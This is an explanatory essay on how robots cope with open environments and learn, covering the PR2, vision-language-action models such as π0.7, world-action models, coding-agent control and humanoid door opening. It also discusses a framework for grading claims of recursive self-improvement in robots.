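# What robots can do in open environments, how they improve themselves, and what this shows about recursive self-improvement

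## Open environments, robot learning and recursive self-improvement

A mobile manipulator is a robot that can both move around and handle objects. Willow Garage, a research group in Silicon Valley, built an early one, the two-armed, wheeled PR2. In *Opening Doors on the Way to a Personal Robot*, Markoff (2009) reported that the PR2 had opened and passed through 10 doors and plugged itself into 10 standard wall sockets in less than an hour. William Whittaker, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, called it "unprecedented" for a robot to find its way around a building reliably and recharge itself repeatedly. The PR2 also travelled the marathon distance of 26.2 miles inside Willow Garage's office in more than four days.

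Nearly seven weeks later, the New York Times article *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) opened with the same robot, which could open doors and recharge itself, then moved on to computer viruses that nobody can stop and Predator drones. The article reported on a private meeting that February at Asilomar in California, where computer scientists had debated whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control over computers. It also mentioned the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 proposed an "intelligence explosion" in which smart machines design still smarter ones. The scientists were less worried than the headline suggested. Their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), described overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control, though some members wanted a better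 definition of "intelligence explosion" before anyone judged its likelihood.

Getting through a door is very different from designing a better machine, and the article gave no argument for how one leads to the other. Researchers now use the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) for something similar to Good's idea. In RSI, a system revises the procedure by which it improves, then uses the revised procedure to improve further. Whether robots are relevant to RSI depends on how well they act in places nobody prepared for them and how much of their own learning process they change.

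### Open environments

The Times wrote that the PR2 had "proved it could navigate the real world" after it navigated Willow Garage's own office. Popular Science reported that the office complied with the Americans with Disabilities Act, so it had no stairs or round doorknobs, and that the engineers had programmed the robot to skip locked doors and move on to other outlets. A 2014 retrospective on the company in IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine added that the doors could not have self-closing springs and that the plugs had to be clear of obstacles. People were still in the building, and a description of one filmed run, reproduced in *Robot Hunts For Outlets, Steals Electricity*, mentions a crowded office and a person who suddenly stood in the way. So many employees ran programs to watch the robot's progress that its navigation software ran short of computing power, and the robot continued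 more slowly.

An open environment is a place that nobody built or arranged for the robot, with objects, layouts and people it has not encountered before. The usual contrast is with a factory. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a production line as a place whose designers try to prevent surprises, with human supervisors to step in when one occurs. A welding robot does adjust its movements to what it senses, but engineers designed its cell together with the robot and anticipated most of the variation. In a stranger's kitchen, the drawers may have handles of a kind the robot has never gripped, the kettle may be standing on the object it has to pick up, and somebody may walk in halfway through the task.

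*MessyNav* (2026), a paper on robots that clear obstacles out of their own path, treats new objects, new places and changed context as separate difficulties. For example, a robot can safely push aside a packaged extension cord but should leave the same cord alone when it is plugged into a socket, so the robot has to judge the cord's situation as well as recognise it. The paper requires robots to handle all three difficulties zero-shot, meaning without training on the particular place, object or task under test.

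In a household, the robot must also work out what the job is, whereas in a factory cell an engineer has decided this in advance. *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a set of tests for household robots, therefore measures whether a robot can discover what needs doing and recover when something goes wrong, as well as whether it can carry out the movements. The PR2's office was less open than a household but more open than a factory cell, since it was a working building with people in it, but its doors and sockets suited the robot.

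### Policies and how robots acquire them

A policy is the program or neural network that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. Engineers can write a policy by hand, but most recent work trains one. The simplest way to start is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely, either to get a task done or to record how to do it. Each recording pairs what the robot sensed at each moment with what the person made it do.

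Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce those recordings. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the aim as finding parameters that make the policy choose actions similar to the expert's in the states the expert encountered. *TeleDex* (2026), which presents a teleoperation tool, includes an example. Its developers recorded 120 demonstrations of a simulated robot putting a banana and then an orange on a plate, and trained a plain neural network on camera images and the robot's joint readings. The network completed the task in 16 of 20 trials, or 80%, but with so few trials the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. The test also used the same simulated task as the demonstrations, so it is weak evidence of how well the network would work in a real kitchen.

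Plain imitation is weak in states the expert never encountered. If a robot's hand drifts somewhere the demonstrator's hand never went, the recordings contain no direct guidance on what to do there. Plain imitation also doesn't let the robot learn from its own failures.

Reinforcement learning does use them. The robot tries things, receives a score (the reward) for what happens, and training shifts the policy towards whatever raises the expected total. In the usual notation, which *LeRobot* (2026) sets out in describing an open-source robot-learning library, the policy π should maximise

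$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here r is the reward at each step t, T is the last step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

To learn this way, a robot must sometimes take an action other than the one it currently rates best. Gammelli and colleagues explain that a policy that always takes the same action in a given state observes only that action's reward, so it has nothing to compare it with. A common remedy is to pick a random action with some small probability and the best-rated action the rest of the time. Random actions are harmless in a computer game, but a physical robot that acts at random can drop things or damage itself. After many attempts, someone also has to perform a reset, which means returning the scene to its starting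 state so that the robot can try again.

These costs explain why *LeRobot* calls imitation the pragmatic alternative. Imitation needs no hand-designed reward and carries less risk from exploration. The two methods can also be combined, since some reinforcement learning algorithms can use teleoperated recordings so that the robot does not start from nothing.

### Success rate and partial progress

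The main measurement in robotics is the success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the whole task. A robot that carries a full cup across a room but drops it at the table has failed. Many researchers therefore also report partial progress, by dividing a task into stages and counting how many the robot finishes. *Learning to Use Imagination* (2026) reports the share of attempts that reach each successive stage, and the figure for the last stage is the success rate. *X2Real* (2026), a simulation benchmark, gives each task 10 points spread over its stages but keeps final success as the main result. A robot that opens a drawer and later bumps it shut keeps the points for opening it.

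Partial scores give information that pass-or-fail results leave out. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) scored the same robot trials both ways and measured how many trials a statistical test needed to tell which of two policies was better. Across the comparisons, the test needed 1,419 trials in total with progress scores, 560 fewer than with pass-or-fail results. Success rate also does not show how a robot failed, or how rough it was when it succeeded. *SPECOLA* (2026) cites earlier work that found a gap between completing a task and completing it within safety rules.

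Whole-task and stage completion rates can rank systems in opposite orders, so confusing them is a serious error when judging what a robot can do in a home. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) collects results from RoboMemArena, a benchmark of 26 manipulation tasks that depend on memory. In these results, a system called HarnessWAM completes 59.6% of whole tasks and 69.9% of stages, while another, RoboFoundry, completes fewer whole tasks (53.5%) but more stages (72.8%). The two systems had different resources and test procedures, so the results do not establish which design is better. But they show that a robot can complete about 73% of stages and still finish only about half of its tasks.

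### The learner and the improver

Neither measure reveals how a robot came by its ability. For that Han and colleagues, whose survey appeared in October 2026, separate the learner from the improver. The learner, x, is what acts: the policy, the robot's stored skills and memory, and any world model it plans with (a learned model that predicts what will happen if the robot takes a given action). The improver, φ, is the procedure that changes the learner. It selects experience, turns outcomes into feedback, produces updates and decides which updates to keep. Two rules connect them. The rule for x describes ordinary learning:

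$$x_{t+1} = U_{\varphi_t}(x_t, D_t)$$

D is the experience available in round t. The update operation U, working as the current improver directs, turns the old learner and the new experience into the next learner. The improver has a rule of its own:

$$\varphi_{t+1} = R(\varphi_t, x_t, D_t)$$

R is a revision operation, which produces the improver for the next round.

A robot that keeps losing its grip on smooth mugs can train on its failed attempts and learn to hold them better. This training changes x but leaves the improver, φ, as it was, so the robot still chooses practice objects by the same rule and judges grasps by the same test. Reinforcement learning of this kind can run for years and produce an excellent grasper without changing φ.

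Now suppose the system examines its records, finds hardly any examples of slipping, and rewrites the rule that chooses what to practise so that smooth, heavy objects come up more often. If it keeps the new rule and trains on what the rule selects, it has changed φ. This is recursive because the revised φ goes back into the rule for x and governs the next round of learning.

The new rule might be a bad one. Han and colleagues point out that early results are a poor guide, because easy practice can raise a robot's success rate without broadening its ability, while hard practice can lower the rate and still make later learning more useful. Showing that a system revised its improver takes different evidence from showing that the revision helped.

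Whether a component belongs to the learner or the improver depends on what it does. A world model is part of the learner when the robot uses it to plan a movement, and part of the improver when it generates practice data. A change in the exercises does not necessarily mean the improver has changed, because a fixed program can propose harder tasks in response to the robot getting better.

A system meets the definition if it rewrites one part of its improver and keeps the result, even if the program that did the rewriting, R, never changes. This is a fairly weak requirement, and Good had something much larger in mind. But it still excludes the PR2, whose improver was the staff of Willow Garage. The PR2 sold for 400,000 US dollars, and according to IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine, nobody was buying robots at that price to fetch beer or play pool. There was little interest in maintaining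 or extending the demonstration code, and its shortcomings remained.

### Four levels of evidence

Han and colleagues grade claims of self-improvement from L0 to L3, based on what an experiment has established. The examples here illustrate the kind of mechanism each level concerns.

- L0, adaptation within one task: feedback changes the current attempt, and the system discards the change at the reset. RoboMonkey, for instance, samples several candidate actions and checks them before the robot acts.
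- L1, a lasting gain in ability: experience leaves something behind that helps in later, independent attempts. RECAP, from the company Physical Intelligence, retrains a robot's policy on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and experts' corrections, under a learning procedure that stays fixed.
- L2, a revised improver that the system keeps and uses: the system itself changes part of the procedure, and the changed part governs later learning. Eureka writes and rewrites the reward programs that score a robot's behaviour in training, and the next policy trains on the revised reward.
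- L3, proof that the revised improver improves faster: it must produce larger gains than the old one from the same starting learner, with the same resources and on independent tests. The survey looks to software agents for designs of such a test, among them Dream-RSI, which revises its own procedure for exploring solutions.

The extra improvement that L3 requires is called the improver gain. If a system rewrote its training procedure but nobody ran the old procedure alongside the new one for comparison, the project can have a good case for L2 but none for L3.

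The levels do not rank robots by skill or by how little human help they need. A robot that corrects itself skilfully during a task but retains nothing afterwards is evidence for L0 only. A clumsy simulated arm can support a claim at L2 if its software keeps and reuses a rewritten reward. A high success rate in unfamiliar kitchens does not by itself fit any level, because it measures x at one moment and does not show whether the ability came from the robot's own experience, a larger set of demonstrations or a team of engineers.

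## How robot foundation models turn images and instructions into movement

A robot foundation model is a large neural network trained on data from many robots and tasks so that it can serve as the policy for all of them. The main kind is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements. Physical Intelligence, which developed RECAP, has published unusually detailed descriptions of its series of VLAs, including π0.5 (April 2025) and π0.7 (April 2026).

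### From an instruction to a movement

To follow an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", π0.7 uses images from a camera facing forward and one on each wrist, and on some robots another facing backward. It also receives up to six frames of history from these cameras, spaced a second apart, and the positions of the robot's joints. A vision encoder turns the images into lists of numbers in the same format the model uses for words, so the same network can process both.

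That network is called the backbone. In π0.7 it began as Gemma 3, a general vision-language model from Google with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Gemma's earlier training on images and text covered what cups and sinks look like. Training on robot data then has to link those images and words to movements.

π0.5 first turns the instruction into a smaller one. It writes a short text, such as "pick up the cup", and generates movement from that text instead of the original command. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, express the two stages as

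$$\pi(a, \hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell) = \pi(a \mid o, \hat{\ell})\;\pi(\hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell)$$

Here o is what the robot senses, ℓ is the full command, ℓ̂ is the subtask, and a is the movement. The last factor selects the subtask, and the factor before it produces the movement for it. While the arm is reaching for the cup, the part of the model that moves it does not use the word "sink". In π0.7, a second network of the same design writes the subtasks, or a person can supply them.

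A smaller network, the action expert, reads the backbone's internal activity and produces an action chunk, a short run of movements. In π0.7, the action expert has 860 million parameters, bringing the total to about 5 billion, and a chunk contains 50 commands. Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second. The robot executes only the first 15 or 25 commands before it switches to a new chunk based on newer images, so if somebody moves the cup, the arm can change course within about half a second, plus the model's computing time.

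A simple controller drives the motors towards each commanded position. The π0.5 robots have no separate path planner or collision detection, so avoiding a wine glass beside the cup depends entirely on the network.

### Flow matching

A robot can usually reach a cup in more than one good way. If a kettle is in front of the cup, some demonstrators will have gone to the left of it and others to the right, and a network that learned the average of the two paths would steer the gripper into the kettle. π0.7 and its predecessors avoid this with flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into one plausible movement.

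In training, the software takes a recorded chunk A, draws a chunk of random numbers ε of the same size, and mixes them:

$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon$$

The number τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded movement). The network v receives the mixture and the robot's observation o, and has to output the direction that leads from the noise to the recording, which is A − ε. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make the average squared error as small as possible:

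$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(A^{\tau}, \tau, o) - (A - \varepsilon) \big\|^2$$

To produce a movement, the software starts from fresh noise and follows the network's directions in small steps of size δ:

$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, \tau, o)$$

Suppose a chunk were a single number. If the recorded movement is 4 cm and the noise is −1, the direction is 4 − (−1) = 5, and ten steps of 0.1 × 5 lead from −1 to 4. A real robot has no recording to aim at, so the network outputs the average direction for mixtures like the current one. Depending on the starting noise, the steps usually lead to the route left of the kettle or the route right of it, and rarely to a path in between.

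*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) used ten steps, and π0.7 uses five. (The π0 paper prints the target as ε − A, but with that sign its own stepping rule would move away from the recording.) Only the action expert reruns at each step, because the backbone's results for the images and text stay the same. The backbone also has its own training target, which is to predict movements in a compressed code, as if they were words. Training blocks the action expert's corrections from reaching the backbone.

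### Why control must be fast and smooth

A robot that takes 50 commands a second needs one every 20 milliseconds. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) reports that π0 needs 46 milliseconds on a high-end graphics card just to process its inputs, before the first flow-matching step. If the robot waits for each new chunk of commands, it pauses between chunks. The pauses waste time and change how the arm moves, so the model encounters situations that its training recordings don't contain.

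An alternative is to compute the next chunk while the robot executes the current one, but the two chunks may follow different routes. If the old one passes above an obstacle and the new one below it, switching between them makes the arm jerk, and averaging them can produce a movement that follows neither route.

Black, Galliker and Levine solve this by holding fixed the commands that the robot will have executed by the time the new chunk is ready. Flow matching then fills in the rest of the chunk to agree with them, much as photo software fills in a missing patch. On π0.5 this worked with delays of more than 300 milliseconds, even for lighting a match, and the robot made the same movements 20% faster than when it stopped to wait for each chunk. π0.7 was trained with simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds. Its actual computing time is 38 to 127 milliseconds, depending on how many images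 it receives.

### π0.5 and the value of other robots' data

Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 partly on about 400 hours of recordings of mobile manipulators doing chores in about 100 homes. These recordings made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest included data from robot arms fixed in place in other homes, data from various robots in laboratories, and images and questions from the web.

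To find out what each source contributed, the company trained versions of the model without it, a method known as ablation. It then asked the robot to pick up particular objects and put them away in homes absent from the training data. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), the announcement of the model, gives the share of objects that ended up in the right place:

| Training data | Familiar kinds of object | Unfamiliar kinds of object |
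|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| No web data | 82% | 74% |
| No laboratory data from other robots | 67% | 49% |
| No data from fixed arms in other homes | 57% | 31% |

Web data made almost no difference for familiar kinds of object but helped with unfamiliar ones, presumably because the web contains pictures of nearly everything. Robot data from other homes mattered most, even though it came from arms that could not drive around. The full model unexpectedly did better on unfamiliar objects than on familiar ones, which suggests that the two sets differed in difficulty, so comparing figures within a column is safer than comparing them across a row. Removing a source also reduces the total amount of data, and the table doesn't show how much of the effect comes from that rather than from losing a particular kind of data.

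A second experiment did control for the quantity of data. The π0.5 team trained models on mobile-manipulator data from between 3 and 104 locations, keeping the number of distinct samples the same. Performance on chores in mock homes generally rose with the number of locations, and with 104 it was similar to that of a model also trained on data from the test homes. Results were much worse when the team trained on the test homes but left out the other data sources, so broad experience from elsewhere apparently helped more than data from the test homes.

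The team also compared ways of choosing subtasks. π0.5 did slightly better with subtasks it chose itself than with those chosen by a human expert, and it did worst with those chosen by GPT-4, a general language model without robot training.

In three real homes, π0.5 put away dishes and laundry in tasks that took about two to five minutes and were scored with credit for partial progress. It had persistent trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, and its arm sometimes hid the spill it was supposed to wipe. It also sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away.

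### π0.7 and notes on how each recording went

Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 on much messier data, including failed attempts, demonstrations with mistakes, videos of people, and recordings of robots running earlier models. The company had trained one of those models, described in *π*0.6* (2025), with reinforcement learning. A network that simply imitated all this data would mix good technique with bad.

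Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) handle the problem in *π0.7* by adding notes to the prompt about how each recording went. The notes give the length of the attempt, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake at that moment. During training, the model learns which movements go with which notes. When the robot is working, the prompt always specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a fairly fast attempt.

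The prompt can also contain more detailed language and subgoal images. A subgoal image shows what a camera should see at the end of the current step, such as a gripper closed around the handle of a cup. This shows the model where to grip, which the words "pick up the cup" leave open. A separate image generator with 14 billion parameters makes these images from the current view and the subtask. This takes 1.25 seconds on four powerful processors, so the robot keeps moving while it waits. Training randomly omits parts of the prompt so that the model also works without them.

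Ai and colleagues tested the notes on laundry folding. They sorted human demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained models with and without the notes, first on the best 30% of the recordings and then with worse ones added. More data could make the models without notes worse, while those with notes kept improving even as the average quality of the data fell. This matters for self-improvement because a robot's own attempts vary greatly in quality, and the notes let a model learn from all of them. But people scored the recordings and marked the mistakes, and the company decided what to train on, so in Han and colleagues' terms, π0.7 is a better learner whose improver is still mostly a team of engineers.

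### Folding laundry with an unfamiliar robot

Physical Intelligence tested π0.7 on folding shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, which are heavy industrial machines. It had no recordings of these arms folding laundry. Most of its folding data came from a smaller, lighter two-armed robot, whose operators often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table. On the UR5e, π0.7 instead gripped the shirt from straight above, which suits the longer arms better.

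With subgoal images, it folded the shirt in 80% of attempts. For comparison, the company asked ten of its most experienced teleoperators to fold a shirt with the UR5e. The operators averaged 375 hours of practice on various robots but had never tried this task on this one, and they got no warm-up. They succeeded in 80.6% of attempts and scored somewhat higher on partial progress (90.9%, against 85.6% for the model).

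The operators made 30 attempts in total. (Thirty pass-or-fail attempts cannot give exactly 80.6%, so the count or the scoring must differ slightly from the description.) With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval around 80% runs from about 63% to 90%, and a real difference could easily go undetected. The operators were also on their first few tries and would probably improve with an afternoon's practice. Still, the result is good evidence that a skill can transfer between quite different robots.

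### New appliances, and where π0.7 fails

The evidence on new appliances is harder to interpret. Physical Intelligence's announcement of *π0.7* (2026) describes asking the robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. Given only that command, the robot completed part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The company then used those spoken instructions to train the network that writes subtasks, without anyone having to teleoperate the arms. After that, the robot could do the task about as well on its own as with a coach.

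Physical Intelligence searched the training data for anything similar to loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. It found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some footage in DROID, a public dataset, and called these quite different from what its robot did. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disagrees about the DROID footage, in which a robot arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to loading a sweet potato. Ai and colleagues concede that with so much data it is hard to say which tasks are really new, and argue that generalisation consists of recombining familiar pieces.

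The Decoder's point seems right about the air fryer result, which is weak evidence that π0.7 can invent a procedure. The point weakens the practical claim less, because DROID used a different robot and the kitchen was new. The shirt result is clearer evidence, because the company knows which of its robots have folded laundry.

Ai and colleagues report that success rates are often above 90% on familiar tasks, and between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar tasks or familiar tasks on an unfamiliar robot. Patterns in the training data can also override an instruction. In π0.7's training recordings, robots moved food from the fridge to the microwave but never from the microwave to the fridge. When instructed to move food back to the fridge, π0.7 needed subgoal images to succeed.

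### Learning a short task from one example

Coaching works only if someone can put the task into words, and some tasks, such as pressing two Lego bricks together, are much easier to show than to describe. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, presents a model that can copy a task from a single recording without retraining.

GEN-1.5, the successor to the company's GEN-1, generates movements from a window holding the last 30 seconds of video and other sensor data. To teach it a task, an operator places a recording of 3 to 12 seconds in that window. The recording includes both images and movements, and might show a person unzipping a pouch with a pair of handheld grippers. The rest of the window holds the robot's live observations. The model then continues the sequence by unzipping the pouch in front of it, without any change to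 its parameters.

Across ten tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet, this worked 59% of the time on average. If the operator puts two recordings in the window, the robot can perform one task and then the other, adding connecting movements that neither recording contains. Generalist AI did not train the model to learn from examples this way and does not know why it can. One of its guesses is that physical work is full of repeated cycles, so a model that predicts the next movement learns to spot a pattern and extend it.

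The company also retrained the model briefly, making ten updates to its parameters based on five minutes of recordings per task (about 50 demonstrations). This raised the average success rate to 83%. The updates changed the parameters by less than 0.15%, which suggests they mostly drew out abilities the model already had. All the tasks were short and simple, and Generalist AI describes skills learned from the window as more brittle than those learned from retraining.

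A skill held only in the context window is lost once the example leaves it, so this kind of learning is closest to L0 on Han and colleagues' scale. The ten-update version lasts, but it relies on human demonstrations and a training procedure that people designed. GEN-1.5 does reduce the time needed to teach a robot something small, from hours of data collection to a few seconds.

### Predicting the future along with the movement

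The backbone of a VLA learns mainly from still images and text. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, argue that this teaches a model what a shoelace is but little about how to untie one. Their alternative is a world-action model, which predicts future images together with the robot's movements. Their system, DreamZero from NVIDIA, starts from a video generator with 14 billion parameters. It treats the problem as a product of two parts:

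$$\pi(o', a \mid o, c, q) = \pi(o' \mid o, c, q)\;\pi(a \mid o, o', q)$$

In this equation, o is the video so far, o′ is the video to come, c is the instruction and q is the position of the joints. The first factor on the right predicts how the scene will look as the cup travels to the sink. The second infers which movements would produce those images. DreamZero does both in one network, using flow matching. After each chunk of movement, the software replaces the predicted frames with real camera images, so errors in the predicted video don't build up.

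Ye and colleagues compared DreamZero with two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's own GR00T N1.6, in new places with new objects. They scored task progress, which gives credit for partly completed tasks. On tasks that appeared in its training data, DreamZero averaged 62.2%, against 27.4% for the better VLA. On ten tasks that did not, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, it averaged 39.5%, against 16.3%. On a different robot arm, the team also measured how often the models fully completed unfamiliar tasks. DreamZero succeeded in 9 of 40 attempts (22.5%), compared with 5 for GR00T N1.6 and 3 for π0.5. DreamZero's advantage looks real, but most of its attempts in this test failed. The comparison did not include π0.7, which came out two months later.

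Most of DreamZero's failures happened because the predicted video was wrong and the arm followed it. Prediction is also slow. A basic version took 5.7 seconds per chunk on one processor, which the team cut to 150 milliseconds with many optimisations and newer hardware.

Some developers therefore train with video prediction but skip it when the robot is working. The tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) lists this as one of four ways to combine video prediction with movement generation. The other three are generating the future video first, using only the video model's internal features, and generating video and movement together, as DreamZero does. In *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (2026), Zhou, Ni and colleagues tested whether skipping video prediction does any harm. They built two versions of a model that differed only in whether the movement network could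 read the part that represents the future.

In simulated tasks like those in training, the two versions performed almost equally well, with success rates of 97.75% and 96.85%. When the team changed conditions such as camera angle, lighting and layout, the version with access to the future succeeded 67.72% of the time and the other 53.75%. The gap was far larger, at 69.9% against 5.9%, when both versions had watched videos of new tasks without any record of the movements.

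However, the model got almost all of the benefit from a single pass over future frames that were still pure noise, without finishing the images. Zhou and colleagues used this to build a version that ran 3.8 times as fast as full prediction and scored 79.5% under the changed conditions. Most of the benefit seems to come from the first stage of computing a prediction, and hardly any from the finished images.

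### Controlling a robot by writing programs

A coding agent (a language model that writes, runs and revises programs over many steps) can also control a robot. For the cup, it might write a program that calls one function to find the cup in the camera image, another to compute a grip and a third to move the arm. This approach requires working functions but no demonstrations of the task.

*Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) compares several ways of dividing the work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can control an arm directly by inspecting the scene, choosing the gripper's next position, and looking again after each move. This is flexible, but every move requires a new query to a very large model. In an older method, Code as Policies, the model writes the whole program beforehand, and the program then determines what the robot does. In the paper's own system, the agent writes tools that each carry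 out a complete motion, and control returns to the agent between motions.

It is not obvious how much of the resulting skill comes from the agent. *CaP-X* (2026) tested 12 models and found that success rates fell as the researchers removed building blocks that people had designed. For example, a reliable grasping function written by an engineer removes much of the difficulty of picking up a cup. *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026) cites *CaP-X* as finding that ready-made functions help small models most.

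Newer systems depend less on such help. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) describes RAX, in which a coding agent explores without hand-designed building blocks, starting from at most a few goal images or demonstrations, and turns successful sequences of actions into programs. It works in simulation and on real robots, including mobile and humanoid ones. FAEA runs a standard Claude coding agent on simulated tasks, but gives it access to the simulator's internal state, which is not available in the real world.

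Coding agents can also use VLAs as tools. *Embodied First Exam* describes the Physical Agency orchestrator, which plans the steps of a task, calls a VLA or a ready-made skill for each one, checks the outcome and tries to recover from failures. For example, it could use the VLA to grip the cup, which requires fast, precise movement, and the slower language model to check that the cup had reached the sink.

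## Opening and passing through doors

To get through a closed door, a robot has to find the handle, grip it, apply force and move its whole body in one task. Unlike a cup, which the hand can move freely, a door turns only around its hinges, and many doors have a closer, a spring or hydraulic arm that shuts them again. The PR2's ten doors in 2009 had no self-closing springs or round knobs, which made the task much easier. Calvert's dissertation, *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), uses doors as the main test for humanoid robots at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) and reviews door-opening robots going back to 2008.

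### From the handle to the other side

The robot first has to find the handle and work out which way the door opens. IHMC's newest humanoid, Alex, uses an object detector to find the handle and door panel in images from its head cameras. A line from the centre of the handle to the centre of the panel points towards the hinges. To tell a closed push door from a closed pull door, the software checks the depth measurements for a recess, because the panel sits back inside its frame on the push side (Calvert, Penco and colleagues, 2026). A wheeled robot in Calvert's review finds the opening direction from the forces it measures when it tests the door.

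To grip a door handle, a robot must position its hand to within a centimetre or two. In *On realizing autonomous transport services in multi story buildings* (Schulze, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a wheeled delivery robot reached for the handles of four doors, 15 times each. On any one door, the hand arrived within about 1.5 cm of its target. Over all the attempts, the positions varied by about 3 cm, roughly the length of the usable part of a lever. The hand can't apply enough torque if it grips closer to the pivot, and it slides off if it grips closer to the tip.

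The robot then has to keep the handle turned until the latch clears the frame. On a break-room door with a strong lever spring, Alex turned the lever, but the door latched again before it had moved. Calvert and colleagues fixed this by making Alex twist its torso immediately after turning the lever.

Once the latch is free, the hand has to follow an arc. If the handle is a distance r from the hinges and the door has opened by an angle θ, the handle has moved sideways, towards the hinges, by

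$$d = r\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

With the handle 0.8 m from the hinges and the door open by 30 degrees, the handle has moved sideways by d = 0.8 × (1 − 0.866), or about 11 cm, and 40 cm towards the robot. A hand that pulled straight back would end up 11 cm to one side of the handle, so in practice it would either slip off or pull hard against the hinges. The error is only 1.2 cm at 10 degrees, so a straight pull can seem to work at first, but it grows to 40 cm at 60 degrees. The handle also rotates with the door, so the gripper has to rotate with it or let the handle turn in its grasp.

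IHMC's software calculates the door's arc and moves the robot's hand along it. A flexible arm can open a door without this calculation because it gives way sideways and lets the hinges guide it. Calvert's review includes a 2010 robot by Jain and Kemp that pulled with a hook on a flexible arm and had no model of what it was opening. It opened cabinet doors and drawers in 37 of 40 attempts.

The same formula shows how far the door must open before the robot can pass. A door 0.9 m wide that has opened by an angle θ leaves a straight passage of 0.9 × (1 − cos θ), which is 12 cm at 30 degrees and 45 cm at 60. A robot 50 cm wide needs the door open about 64 degrees, and even that leaves no clearance on either side.

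A robot can open a door and still fail to get through it. One four-legged robot in Calvert's review passed through a spring-loaded door in all 20 attempts from the pull side and 18 of 20 from the push side. In both failures, it opened the door but got stuck on a protruding part of the doorway that was missing from the simulation it was trained in.

Where the robot stands to grip the handle also affects whether it can get out of the door's way. In simulated tests from 2023, planning the approach, opening and passage together produced a workable plan every time, while planning them separately did so in 76% to 80% of cases. The tests gave the planner the type of door and the position of the handle in advance.

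### Why self-closing pull doors are hardest

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson set a series of challenges for robots in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. In the first event, robots had to go through doors. Bronze was for a push door with a round knob, silver for a self-closing push door with a lever handle, and gold for the same kind of door opened by pulling. Entrants had to submit an uncut, normal-speed video of a robot working autonomously, and the robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had. IHMC won bronze in October 2025 with a time of 18 seconds.

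A robot can open a push door by moving forward, and can hold it open against the door closer with its arm or body as it walks through. A pull door swings into the space where the robot is standing, so the robot has to stand to one side or back away before going through.

Pulling a door open also turns the handle away from the doorway, and at 90 degrees the panel is between the handle and the robot's path. The robot has to let go of the handle and hold the door by its other face or its edge. If the door has a closer, it starts to shut as soon as the robot lets go.

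Holson says a robot can either block a self-closing pull door with a second limb or get through before it closes. Calvert describes a tracked robot from 2015 that held the door open with one of its flippers while its only hand moved round to the inside. It took 118 seconds to get through, compared with 83 for a self-closing push door, and it succeeded roughly 60% of the time across all types of door. A robot that Holson once programmed needed more than four minutes and a special doorstop to get through such a pull door.

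The force a robot needs to hold a door open also depends on where it holds the door, because the door closer exerts a torque, which is force multiplied by distance from the hinges. If 30 newtons at the handle, 0.8 m from the hinges, will hold a door open, a hand half that distance from the hinges must apply 60 newtons. A humanoid also has to keep its balance, since the closing door can hit it from the side while it is stepping through the doorway.

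In December 2025 Physical Intelligence reported a robot that could open and pass through a self-closing lever-handle door, which it counted as the gold-medal task. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the company further trained a model based on π0.6 on demonstrations of each Olympic task. On average, the resulting policies succeeded in 52% of attempts and made 72% progress, but the paper gives no separate figures for the door. The result shows that a robot can do this task, but its success rate on the door could be well above or below 52%.

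### Scripted behaviour

IHMC's robots use behaviours that an expert operator builds from small actions, such as walking to a point, turning a lever or checking whether the doorway is clear. The robot adjusts these behaviours to the position of the door it sees and runs them without outside help. In one run, Alex took 45 seconds to go through a pull door with a lever handle: 12 on the approach, 4 on the latch, 15 on pulling the door clear and 14 on walking through. A push door took 34 seconds.

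Humanoids can now get through doors much faster than they could a decade ago. At the time of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US government competition that ended in 2015, one team's humanoid took 9 minutes 23 seconds to get through a pull door and 7 minutes 40 seconds to get through a push door, with people approving the critical steps. IHMC's fastest run, made in 2024 by an earlier humanoid called Nadia, took 14 seconds through a door with a push bar.

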